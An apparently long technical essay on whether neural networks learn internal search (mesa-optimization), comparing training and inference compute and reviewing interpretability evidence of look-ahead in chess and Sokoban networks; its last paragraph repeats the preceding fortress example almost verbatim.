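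This estimate works for any start and goal in any such maze. Wentworth expects many heuristics to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a network that learned to produce them could use them for many problems. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, added that agents often face problems for which they couldn't have memorized even a roughly correct response. Leon Lang, another commenter, pointed out that the recipe hides some difficulties. A planner has to know which constraint to drop, and a computer that lists the open stores still has to go through a database of stores. The point about relaxation moved Vendrov substantially toward expecting A*-like algorithms inside networks, and he added it to his caveats.

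Shah was less impressed by A*. He had meant to include it among the algorithms that compare up to a million plans. He thought its heuristics were very specific to the setting and the goal, and he expected them to become more specialized in more powerful systems. He also asked whether Wentworth meant a system that is one A* search with a permanent goal, or a system that calls A* as a subroutine on one subproblem after another, each with its own target. In the first design, gradient descent can build in heuristics for the permanent goal, so the system doesn't need general-purpose search.

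Wentworth had roughly the subroutine in mind and expected the search to call itself on smaller subproblems. Shah found this plausible and agreed that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected systems to be tuned mostly to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role. He also wondered what such a system's mesa-objective would be, since the goal of its search changes with each subproblem.

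### Search and heuristics at equal compute

In board games, researchers can measure whether search is a good use of a fixed amount of computation. *Rapfi* (2025), a report on a Gomoku program, explains that a more elaborate network judges positions better but takes longer, which leaves time to examine fewer of them. The developers looked for the balance that gave the strongest play for a fixed amount of computation, and tested their network with two kinds of tree search.

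*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. Larger searches made the same network much stronger, up to a plateau. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search compute, down to the point where the network played without looking ahead. Jones was surprised that improving play through search didn't take much less compute than improving it through training, since search has to find a good move for only one position while training has to improve play across all of them. In Hex, then, heuristics can replace search if the network gets more training, but more search still helps after training has ended.

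These programs use hard-coded search, but *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) tested search that a model had learned to carry out in writing. One task was CountDown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The numbers can be combined in 1,152 ways. The researchers trained a small model on written records of a depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before backing up, including all the dead ends. They trained another model on correct solutions only and let it make many independent attempts. With equal inference compute, the model trained on solutions found more answers in CountDown. On hard Sudoku boards, the model that backtracked did better, even though the researchers counted a board as solved if any of the other model's attempts was right.

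The backtracking model did worse on CountDown partly because the search it had copied solved only 57% of the training questions. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each written search, so that the model had to do that step internally, it performed about as well as the model trained on solutions. Reinforcement learning improved the backtracking model at every budget and led it to new strategies. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) reports a related result for search run from outside the model. A program that lets a 7-billion-parameter language model return to earlier partial answers to math problems often reached higher accuracy than other methods with a similar number of tokens.

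Heuristics therefore don't outperform search at every fixed budget. The Sudoku result is the most relevant because the model itself did the backtracking. But it is limited evidence about what training selects, since the researchers gave the model examples of search to imitate.

### Cases that strain the definition

Some of this disagreement is about the word "search". *Searching for Search* (2022) says that beyond the standard examples, researchers don't know what search is. Even A*, which both Vendrov and Wentworth count as search, can do very different amounts of it depending on its distance estimates. It would spread out in every direction if the estimates were always zero, but could go straight to the goal if they were perfect. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes software that trains these estimates, and also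 trains networks to propose the kinds of moves a search explored.

Vendrov counts gradient descent as search because it typically evaluates a great many candidates, but he wouldn't call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent from a good starting point computed by earlier layers. Wentworth counts gradient descent because it works for a broad class of objectives, though he points out that it progresses by following the gradient and almost never by directly comparing candidates. A program can fit a straight line to data by improving a guess with gradient descent, or it can calculate the answer directly by inverting a matrix. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, classes the matrix method as a powerful heuristic because it doesn't weigh any proposals. Two networks could therefore give identical answers even if only one of them searches.

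A harder case is a network trained to imitate a search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes AlphaZero's training method, in which the network suggests moves and a tree search explores them. The search may find that a promising move allows a strong reply, or that an unlikely one leads to better positions. Training then adjusts the network to match how often the search visited each move. After training, developers can run the network without the tree search. Vendrov guessed that such a network doesn't search but might fail in similar ways to a search, because it learned from one. A commenter thought it was probably the clearest example of a system that did search, among those that existed then.

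*clarifying mesa optimization* compares this situation to that of a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics, but years of play shaped them. According to the essay, networks probably contain a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities. Vendrov later suggested testing whether a system behaves as if it were comparing candidates, especially in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the comparison to happen inside the system, so researchers have to look for it there, as they have done with networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

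The game in which SHA-256 scrambles a string after each added letter seems to be the clearest case in which a player has to search, provided each game starts from a new random string. The original version always starts from an empty string and lasts ten turns, so there are only 1,024 possible endings. Whichever player can force a win needs to remember at most 62 moves, and training could store those. Random starting strings make the stored moves useless, and the game then matches the toy model's assumption that tasks share nothing. Computing a ten-turn game would also take more than the 50 sequential steps in Vendrov's illustration, because SHA-256 works in 64 successive rounds and ten turns need 640 of them.

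The reader who proposed the game also suggested a one-player version, which takes very little search. About half of all endings win, so a player who tries endings at random needs two attempts on average. Another commenter described a child learning logic puzzles, at first by trial and error, backing up after mistakes. With practice, she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes at once, but when the puzzles became harder, she returned to trial and error. If networks learn in a similar way, the amount of search will depend on how far a problem is beyond what their existing heuristics can solve.

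### What a larger inference budget changes

Of Vendrov's premises, a larger inference budget most weakens the claim that search takes compute away from a better policy. The claim holds within one forward pass, because layers that compare candidates can't also improve the heuristics. But over a chain of thought, the model reuses the same weights, so additional passes can't add heuristics that training never stored. They are useful only for things like carrying out further steps, checking results and trying alternatives. The limit of 50 sequential steps no longer holds either. Vendrov agreed that the recursive structure of search, in which solving a problem involves solving smaller ones, favors A*-like algorithms, but he thought this applied only to recurrent networks and so not to the transformers in use in 2022. A chain of thought makes a transformer recurrent in the relevant sense.

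This removes an obstacle to search but doesn't make search inevitable. An algorithm can take many steps without comparing plans, as long division does. Developers can also use the same inference budget for a larger model that writes fewer tokens, and then search again competes with better heuristics.

Vendrov's other premise, that gradient descent has little preference for short programs, doesn't depend on inference compute. He thinks gradient descent favors weights that are small overall, which is a different kind of simplicity. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, he argued that if gradient descent strongly favored short programs, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, they could shrink models to about half their size before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that removing half the weights would already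 be a lot, and that he had some mathematics suggesting the two kinds of simplicity are nearly equivalent. Vendrov said his view depended on whether this was true. Until someone settles the question, it is safer to base the case for learned search on search giving better results than on search being short to describe.

Shah's point about generating plans also still holds. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses about 10¹⁶ operations to write 50,000 tokens, ten times the budget he assumed. If writing and judging a plan takes 500 tokens, the model can compare 100 plans, and choosing the best of them supplies less than 7 bits. A million times more compute would add about 20 bits. To do much better, the model has to split the problem into parts or abandon bad plans early. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such a search has to divide a fixed budget between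 considering more alternatives, following them further and judging them more accurately. Accurate judgment comes largely from training. The search that longer inference makes possible is therefore likely to compare a modest number of options proposed by learned heuristics. A model that searches this way could still be a mesa-optimizer, but much of its behavior would depend on which options its heuristics propose, and changing its objective alone might not change those options.

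## How training compute and inference compute compare today

The claim that training uses far more compute than running a model can refer to at least four comparisons:

- training a model, against one task that the trained model performs
- training a model, against everything people use it for until its developer retires it
- generating rollouts, against updating the weights on them, within reinforcement learning
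- the bits of feedback that training receives for each operation, against the bits a search gains

Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on comparing training compute with the compute used on a single task, because a search helps only with the problem it is working on. It also depends on the comparison of bits, because it assumes that training takes less compute than search to provide the same optimization. Total inference compute mostly affects what kind of model developers build. The split within reinforcement learning matters because some of what people count as training compute is used to run the model.

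### Training against a single task

By the rules of thumb given earlier, training uses

training compute ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens)

times as much compute as a task. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters, so that each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

| Task | Operations | Training ÷ task |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token answer | 10¹⁴ | 1 trillion |
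| 100,000-token answer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 billion |
| 100-million-token agent run | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 million |
| 1,000 such runs on one problem | 2 × 10²² | 5,000 |

At 50 tokens a second, a single agent would take 23 days to write 100 million tokens, while a hundred agents working in parallel would take less than six hours. Training still uses millions of times as much compute as this run, so the premise of the 2019 argument holds on this comparison. But the ratio of training compute to inference compute is 200,000 times smaller than for the short answer. The agents would gain about 18 bits if they spent the extra compute on blind guessing, and could gain far more with good checks on partial work.

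The training figure is realistic for current models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some leading models use less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

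Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. At that size and with the same training compute, the ratio for a 100,000-token answer would be about 1 billion instead of 5 billion. Nesov also pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

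According to Kaplan, the training runs are modest because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional compute has. Counting operations therefore understates how much training now achieves. If a new method makes each operation three times as productive, a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves as much as an older run of 3 × 10²⁶, but the ratio in the table doesn't change.

Counting only the final training run also leaves out the experiments that led to it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models with their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went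 on things like small-scale tests, synthetic data and models that were never released. Counting these experiments as part of the optimization that produced a model would raise the ratios in the table roughly tenfold at OpenAI's share. But the experiments mostly help researchers choose a training method, and they don't directly tune the final model's weights.

### Training against all of a model's use

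A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much compute as the model in the table uses to process 500 trillion tokens. Divided among a billion people, roughly the number OpenAI serves, that is 500,000 tokens each, or five long reasoning answers. A popular model can therefore use more compute after training than during it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Over 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If half of OpenAI's year-end capacity served users at a tenth of its peak speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

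Spending figures also suggest that inference uses more compute than final training runs. Inference accounted for about 50% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Final training runs accounted for about 5%, if they were still about a tenth of its research compute. The 5% estimate combines figures from different years, and a dollar doesn't buy the same number of operations in training and inference. Chips often sit partly idle during inference while they wait for data from memory, so the difference in operations is probably smaller than the tenfold difference in spending.

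Training compute and inference compute are both growing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include research as well as inference.

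Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined chip sales with measurements of how well chips run agents. It found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as productive for agents. Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

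Yet high total inference compute does not by itself lead gradient descent to favor search. Compute spent searching for one user's travel route doesn't help with another user's proof, and the training objective doesn't include the future electricity bill unless developers add a penalty for it. A billion short answers may together use more compute than training did without giving the model any more room to search in each one. Total use affects the learned algorithm indirectly, through developers' decisions. Developers who expect heavy use have reason to train a smaller model for longer or to penalize long chains of thought, and the penalty in particular discourages search.

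### Rollouts against weight updates

In reinforcement learning, a model with N active parameters uses about 2N operations to generate each rollout token and another 6N to update the weights on it. If training uses each token once, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the operations. Discarding rollouts raises that share. For example, if training uses only one rollout in four, generation takes 8N operations for every 6N used for updates, or 57% of the total.

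Discarding rollouts is often sensible. Some training methods compare each rollout's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts all fail. If it has a 50% chance, all eight attempts get the same reward less than 1% of the time. Very hard problems can therefore require generating many rollouts for each useful update.

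Generating rollouts usually takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can process a finished rollout all at once during the update. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. Suppose generation runs at 5% of peak speed and updates run at 25%. If no rollouts are discarded, generating them takes a quarter of the operations but about 63% of the chip time.

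This complicates the third step of the 2019 argument, which treats training and running the model as separate places where optimization can happen. During a long training rollout, the model may already be trying approaches and rejecting some of them. That compute counts as training compute, even though the model uses it to search. A large amount of training compute can therefore include a lot of search, and gradient descent updates the model based on whether that search earns rewards.

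Developers can also use long inference to produce training data for another model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing itself. Like AlphaZero, it learned to imitate a tree search guided by its own network, in this case over 25,000 games. The new network played better than the old one even without a search, and it could then guide the search in the next round.

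A language-model developer could similarly have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The inference compute then produces heuristics, because the next model can learn to quickly give answers that the previous one had to search for. Whether it learns the answers or the search depends partly on the training data. Complete chains of thought include failed attempts and show the model how to recover from them, but finished proofs leave these out.

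Much of the remaining research compute is also inference. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson measured OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. These agents help design and run the experiments that lead to new models, so the usual split between research and inference counts some inference as research.

### Bits of feedback per operation

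In pre-training, every token provides feedback, because the training program can compare the model's prediction with the token that came next. If the model needs an average of 2 bits to encode each next token, a text of 100,000 tokens gives up to 200,000 bits of feedback. The exact average depends on the text and on how good the model is.

A 100,000-token rollout with a pass/fail reward gives at most one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to how little information such a reward carries for the length of a long rollout. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

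H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is one half. When p is 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because failure is the expected result. Each rollout token also takes 8N operations, including generation and the update, compared with 6N for a pre-training token. Per operation, pre-training in this example provides about 270,000 times as much feedback as reinforcement learning with a 50% success rate, and 3.3 million times as much as with a 1% success rate.

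Some of these bits are more useful than others. Much of the feedback in pre-training concerns details such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while a pass/fail reward measures success on the task. Reinforcement learning also starts with a model that can already do a lot. Selecting one of a thousand habits the model already has takes only about 10 bits if the feedback distinguishes them well, and a habit such as checking an answer before submitting it can help on many tasks. Developers can also get more feedback from each rollout by rewarding partial progress or checking each step. A score with 100 equally likely values carries up to 6.6 bits.

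Suppose a model solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts, and a reliable checker recognizes the solution. Searching for the solution takes about a thousand attempts and provides 10 bits of optimization. Reinforcement learning gets about 11 bits of feedback in total from a thousand attempts at problems this hard, but it uses four times as many operations as the search because it also has to update the weights. So for hard problems with pass/fail rewards, training doesn't get more bits per operation than search does. But training stores what the model learns in its weights, where it can help with later problems.

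Feedback and optimization power are different quantities, even though both are measured in bits. Feedback limits how finely training can distinguish between possible models, but training may not use all of it. Still, the comparison weakens the fourth step of the argument for reinforcement learning. Pre-training gets far more feedback per operation than blind search. Reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks gets little or no more than blind search, and it depends on lessons from one problem carrying over to others. How well they carry over depends on how much the tasks have in common, and the toy model assumes they have nothing in common.

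### What one kind of compute is worth in the other

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is how much more training it takes to match the performance gain from a given increase in inference. In an early estimate from Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace 15 times as much search, which means that ten times as much search was worth about seven times as much training.

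In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models on math problems. They let a model revise its answers or search among candidates with a learned checker, and chose the method based on each problem's difficulty. Adapting the method this way was up to four times as efficient as best-of-n sampling. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute made it better than a model 14 times its size when both used the same total compute. On the hardest problems, using the compute for pre-training worked better.

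When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 the same year, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with the compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute for inference. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. If both curves are roughly straight, one can approximate performance as

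score = a + b log₁₀(training compute) + c log₁₀(inference compute)

The exchange rate is then c/b, the number of tenfold increases in training compute that match one tenfold increase in inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, citing Jones and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, puts this rate between 0.5 and 1 for pre-training compute, so ten times as much inference compute is worth between three and ten times as much pre-training compute. The essay suggests 0.7 as a rule of thumb. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could use 10,000 times its normal inference compute to perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶.

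An exchange rate below 1 doesn't mean that inference is the more expensive way to improve an answer, because it starts from a much smaller amount of compute. Take the 10²⁶-operation model and its 100,000-token answers. Improving it as much as a tenfold increase in training would either take 9 × 10²⁶ extra operations once, or about 27 times as much inference for every answer. The extra inference comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per answer. It uses less compute in total as long as people need the better performance on fewer than about 1.7 billion answers. With exchange rates of 0.5 and 1, the break-even numbers are about 450 million and 5 billion answers. (This assumes that extra training doesn't change the model's size, and so the cost of each token.)

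For an AI service with a billion users, more training can therefore be the better choice for everyday questions. For a few million hard problems, longer inference takes far less compute. Developers can also vary inference by task, for example by using a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem, while a larger training run uses the same compute whether or not a given user needs it. So the rule that most optimization should happen during training is much weaker when only some tasks need the extra optimization.

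### What newer models show

Newer evidence casts doubt on a single exchange rate between training and inference compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scores 127. The later reasoning model o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

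Better pre-training came with a gain of 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together came with a gain of 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. These figures don't separate the contributions of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which are closely linked because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of thought. A model without that training may not benefit from another 50,000 tokens, and the benefit of the training may disappear if the model has to answer immediately. The formula above misses this dependence because it adds separate terms for training and inference compute.

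The relationship between pre-training and tested ability also seems to change over time. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling roughly four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before. Improvement in its models' scores on the capability index hadn't sped up nearly as much. An exchange rate measured on 2024 models may therefore be wrong for current ones, even on the same tasks.

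Some charts of inference compute compare models that were also trained differently. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview scored about 8–13%, o1 scored 25–32%, and o3 scored 76–88%. The strongest setting of o3 used about 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, but o3 had also received better training, so the gain can't be attributed to inference compute alone. Isolating the effect of inference compute requires varying the amount one model uses.

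### Why returns are roughly logarithmic

Selection among independent attempts would produce curves much like the ones OpenAI published. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of success after n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred, and more than 99.99% after a thousand. Plotted against the number of attempts, n, on a logarithmic axis, this chance forms an S-shaped curve that stays low, rises steeply when n is near 1/p, and then levels off.

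The problems in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If 1,000 problems have per-attempt success rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1 in 100,000, about 200 have rates between 1 and 1/10, another 200 between 1/10 and 1/100, and so on. Ten attempts per problem solve most of the first 200, a hundred solve most of the first 400, and each further tenfold increase adds about 200. Each problem's chance of being solved follows an S-curve as attempts increase, and these curves add up to an almost straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

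The quality of the best of n answers can also grow logarithmically with n. This happens when each additional point of quality makes an answer ten times rarer, so finding one takes about ten times as many attempts.

Logarithmic returns are therefore consistent with a model that tries one approach after another in its chain of thought, but they don't show that it does so. A model that never compares alternatives could produce the same curve if harder problems need much longer calculations. If the number of steps needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the token limit lets the model finish the same number of additional problems. Researchers have to look at what the model does with its tokens to tell the two apart.

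Independent sampling is still a useful baseline. If a model solves far more problems with long reasoning than with independent attempts that use the same number of tokens and an equally good checker, its later steps must be benefiting from its earlier ones. It might be using an earlier failure to choose a better approach, or solving one part of the problem at a time, which can bring much better than logarithmic returns.

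### Where longer inference stops helping

Extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers and on problems that people need a long time to solve. It helps little when the model needs a fact it doesn't know and can't work out or look up, because p in the sampling formula is then close to zero and no practical number of attempts will make up for it.

An unreliable checker also limits accuracy. Suppose the model produces a correct answer 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones will pass the check. If the program chooses randomly among the accepted answers, it will be right about half the time. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they can't raise accuracy above that level. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, accuracy would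 rise to about 91%.

The limit is similar when a model revises its own work. Suppose that each extra round of thinking corrects a wrong answer with probability v and spoils a correct one with probability u. If these probabilities stay the same, accuracy moves toward

v ÷ (u + v)

regardless of where it started. With v = 30% and u = 10%, the limit is 75%. On a hard problem where the model starts at 20% accuracy, one more round raises it to 42% and further rounds bring it closer to 75%. On an easy problem where it starts at 90%, one more round lowers it to 84%, and it keeps falling. This may be part of why models did worse with longer reasoning on Anthropic's simple counting questions with distracting details, where the first answer was often right and more thinking gave the distractions more chances to matter.

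Exchange rates between training and inference compute apply only within these limits. Once accuracy has leveled off, using ten times as much inference does not replace any training, and once accuracy is falling, a model does better if it stops earlier. Training can move the limit by making the model better at recognizing mistakes or at leaving correct answers alone. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* noted in early 2025 that many methods for using extra inference plateaued, but that developers were quickly finding ways to use larger multiples of inference before performance leveled off.

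## Search found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have looked for search in networks' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, because a curve of performance against inference compute can't show whether a model compares alternatives. Games suit this work because their rules are exact and ordinary programs can calculate good sequences of moves, so researchers know roughly what a searching network should represent. Chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provide the clearest evidence that training can produce something like search without anyone programming it.

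### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. For example, a probe might take the activations from the middle of a chess network and predict where the player will move after the opponent's reply. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about that future move. Researchers keep probes simple so that the probe can't compute the answer itself. They also compare it with a probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights, or on the raw board.

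But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so a probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the information guides the network's actions. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way the player would leave each square and another to predict which way a box would move from it. Both were fairly accurate, with F1 scores of 72 for the player probe and 86 for the box probe, out of 100. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probes would predict a different direction. The agent changed its action to match in 49% of cases with the box probe, but in only 7% with the player probe.

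This edit is an example of steering, in which researchers push activations in a direction that represents some concept. In activation patching, they run the network on two nearly identical inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. They can also ablate a component, usually by setting it to zero. Any of these edits can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so an effect is informative when it is much larger than the effect of the same edit elsewhere in the network.

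### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with an outside tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The policy network gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token, so researchers can tell which activations belong to which square.

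The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of it didn't, since these seemed most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position so that Leela's choice changed but the smaller network's barely did. They then patched activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time.

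In layer 10, patching the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so this reduction would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

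The team also found how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from getting information from the follow-up square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe could also identify the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

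This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, as search requires. The effects were stronger when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, as happens when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Such puzzles made up 83% of the selected set but 47% of the original set.

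Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to lines in which the player makes four moves and the opponent three. Information about the player's fourth move was weak but detectable, and seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The layer-12 head also carried information back from these later moves. This depended on how the moves' squares related to each other, and the same patterns applied at different distances into the future. This looks more like a reusable step, which a search would need, than a separate rule for each distance. But a different head mattered more in lines that didn't end in checkmate, and for some types of puzzle no single head mattered much.

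Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about evenly between two good moves. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which would be expected if the network weighed the two lines against each other. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) breaks down the computations of a newer Leela network into simpler features, such as whether an enemy rook defends a square, and traces which features affect each candidate move. On average, the two most probable moves shared only about 13 of their 100 most influential features, and fewer when one move was much more probable. Leela therefore seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel.

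The architecture encourages the network to score moves side by side, because it computes each move's score from the activations on just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. The network combines the scores only at the end, when it turns them into probabilities. Scoring thirty moves this way amounts to search only to the extent that each score reflects what would follow the move.

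### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela doesn't always play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. Playing strength rose slowly to about 1,100 Elo (the standard chess rating) after layer 11, then to about 2,270 over the last three layers. In one puzzle, the early layers ranked greedy captures highest, later layers ranked checks highest, and the winning sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

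Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on 8,648 other puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, and found similar signs of look-ahead. In most cases, the network had rejected a sacrifice in favor of a quiet move. They suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, and tested this by steering it to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

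The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, but the training objective doesn't reward it in these positions. Leela's policy network is trained to match the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Leela's value network, which estimates the chance of winning, also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases.

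A system that picked whichever option it evaluated most highly would have played the correct move. But Leela evaluates those later positions in separate passes, so the policy network doesn't have the results when it chooses. Look-ahead still seems to influence its choice, alongside heuristics that can outweigh it. Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer network, which gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave another capture. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the mate raised this to 91.7%.

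### Strong play without an outside search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess if it learns to imitate a search program's evaluations. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted evaluation.

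The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and about 2,300 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with a tree search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. It had to generalize, but it could have done that with heuristics rather than search.

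In a test with smaller networks, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, one with eight solved 79.5%, and one with 16 solved 81.3%. Doubling the depth again didn't help. Two layers leave hardly any room to follow a line several moves deep, so heuristics probably account for much of the two-layer network's success. The gain from extra depth could come from look-ahead, or from heuristics that build on one another.

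Some positions are also easier to play well by recognition than by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on Leela's transformer networks, gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. One of these networks recognized a fortress, evaluated it as a draw and found the only move that held it. A search would have to follow very long lines to establish that the attacker makes no progress.

 

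One of these networks correctly evaluated such a position as a draw and chose the only move that preserved the draw. A search would have to follow very long lines to show that the attacker makes no progress.
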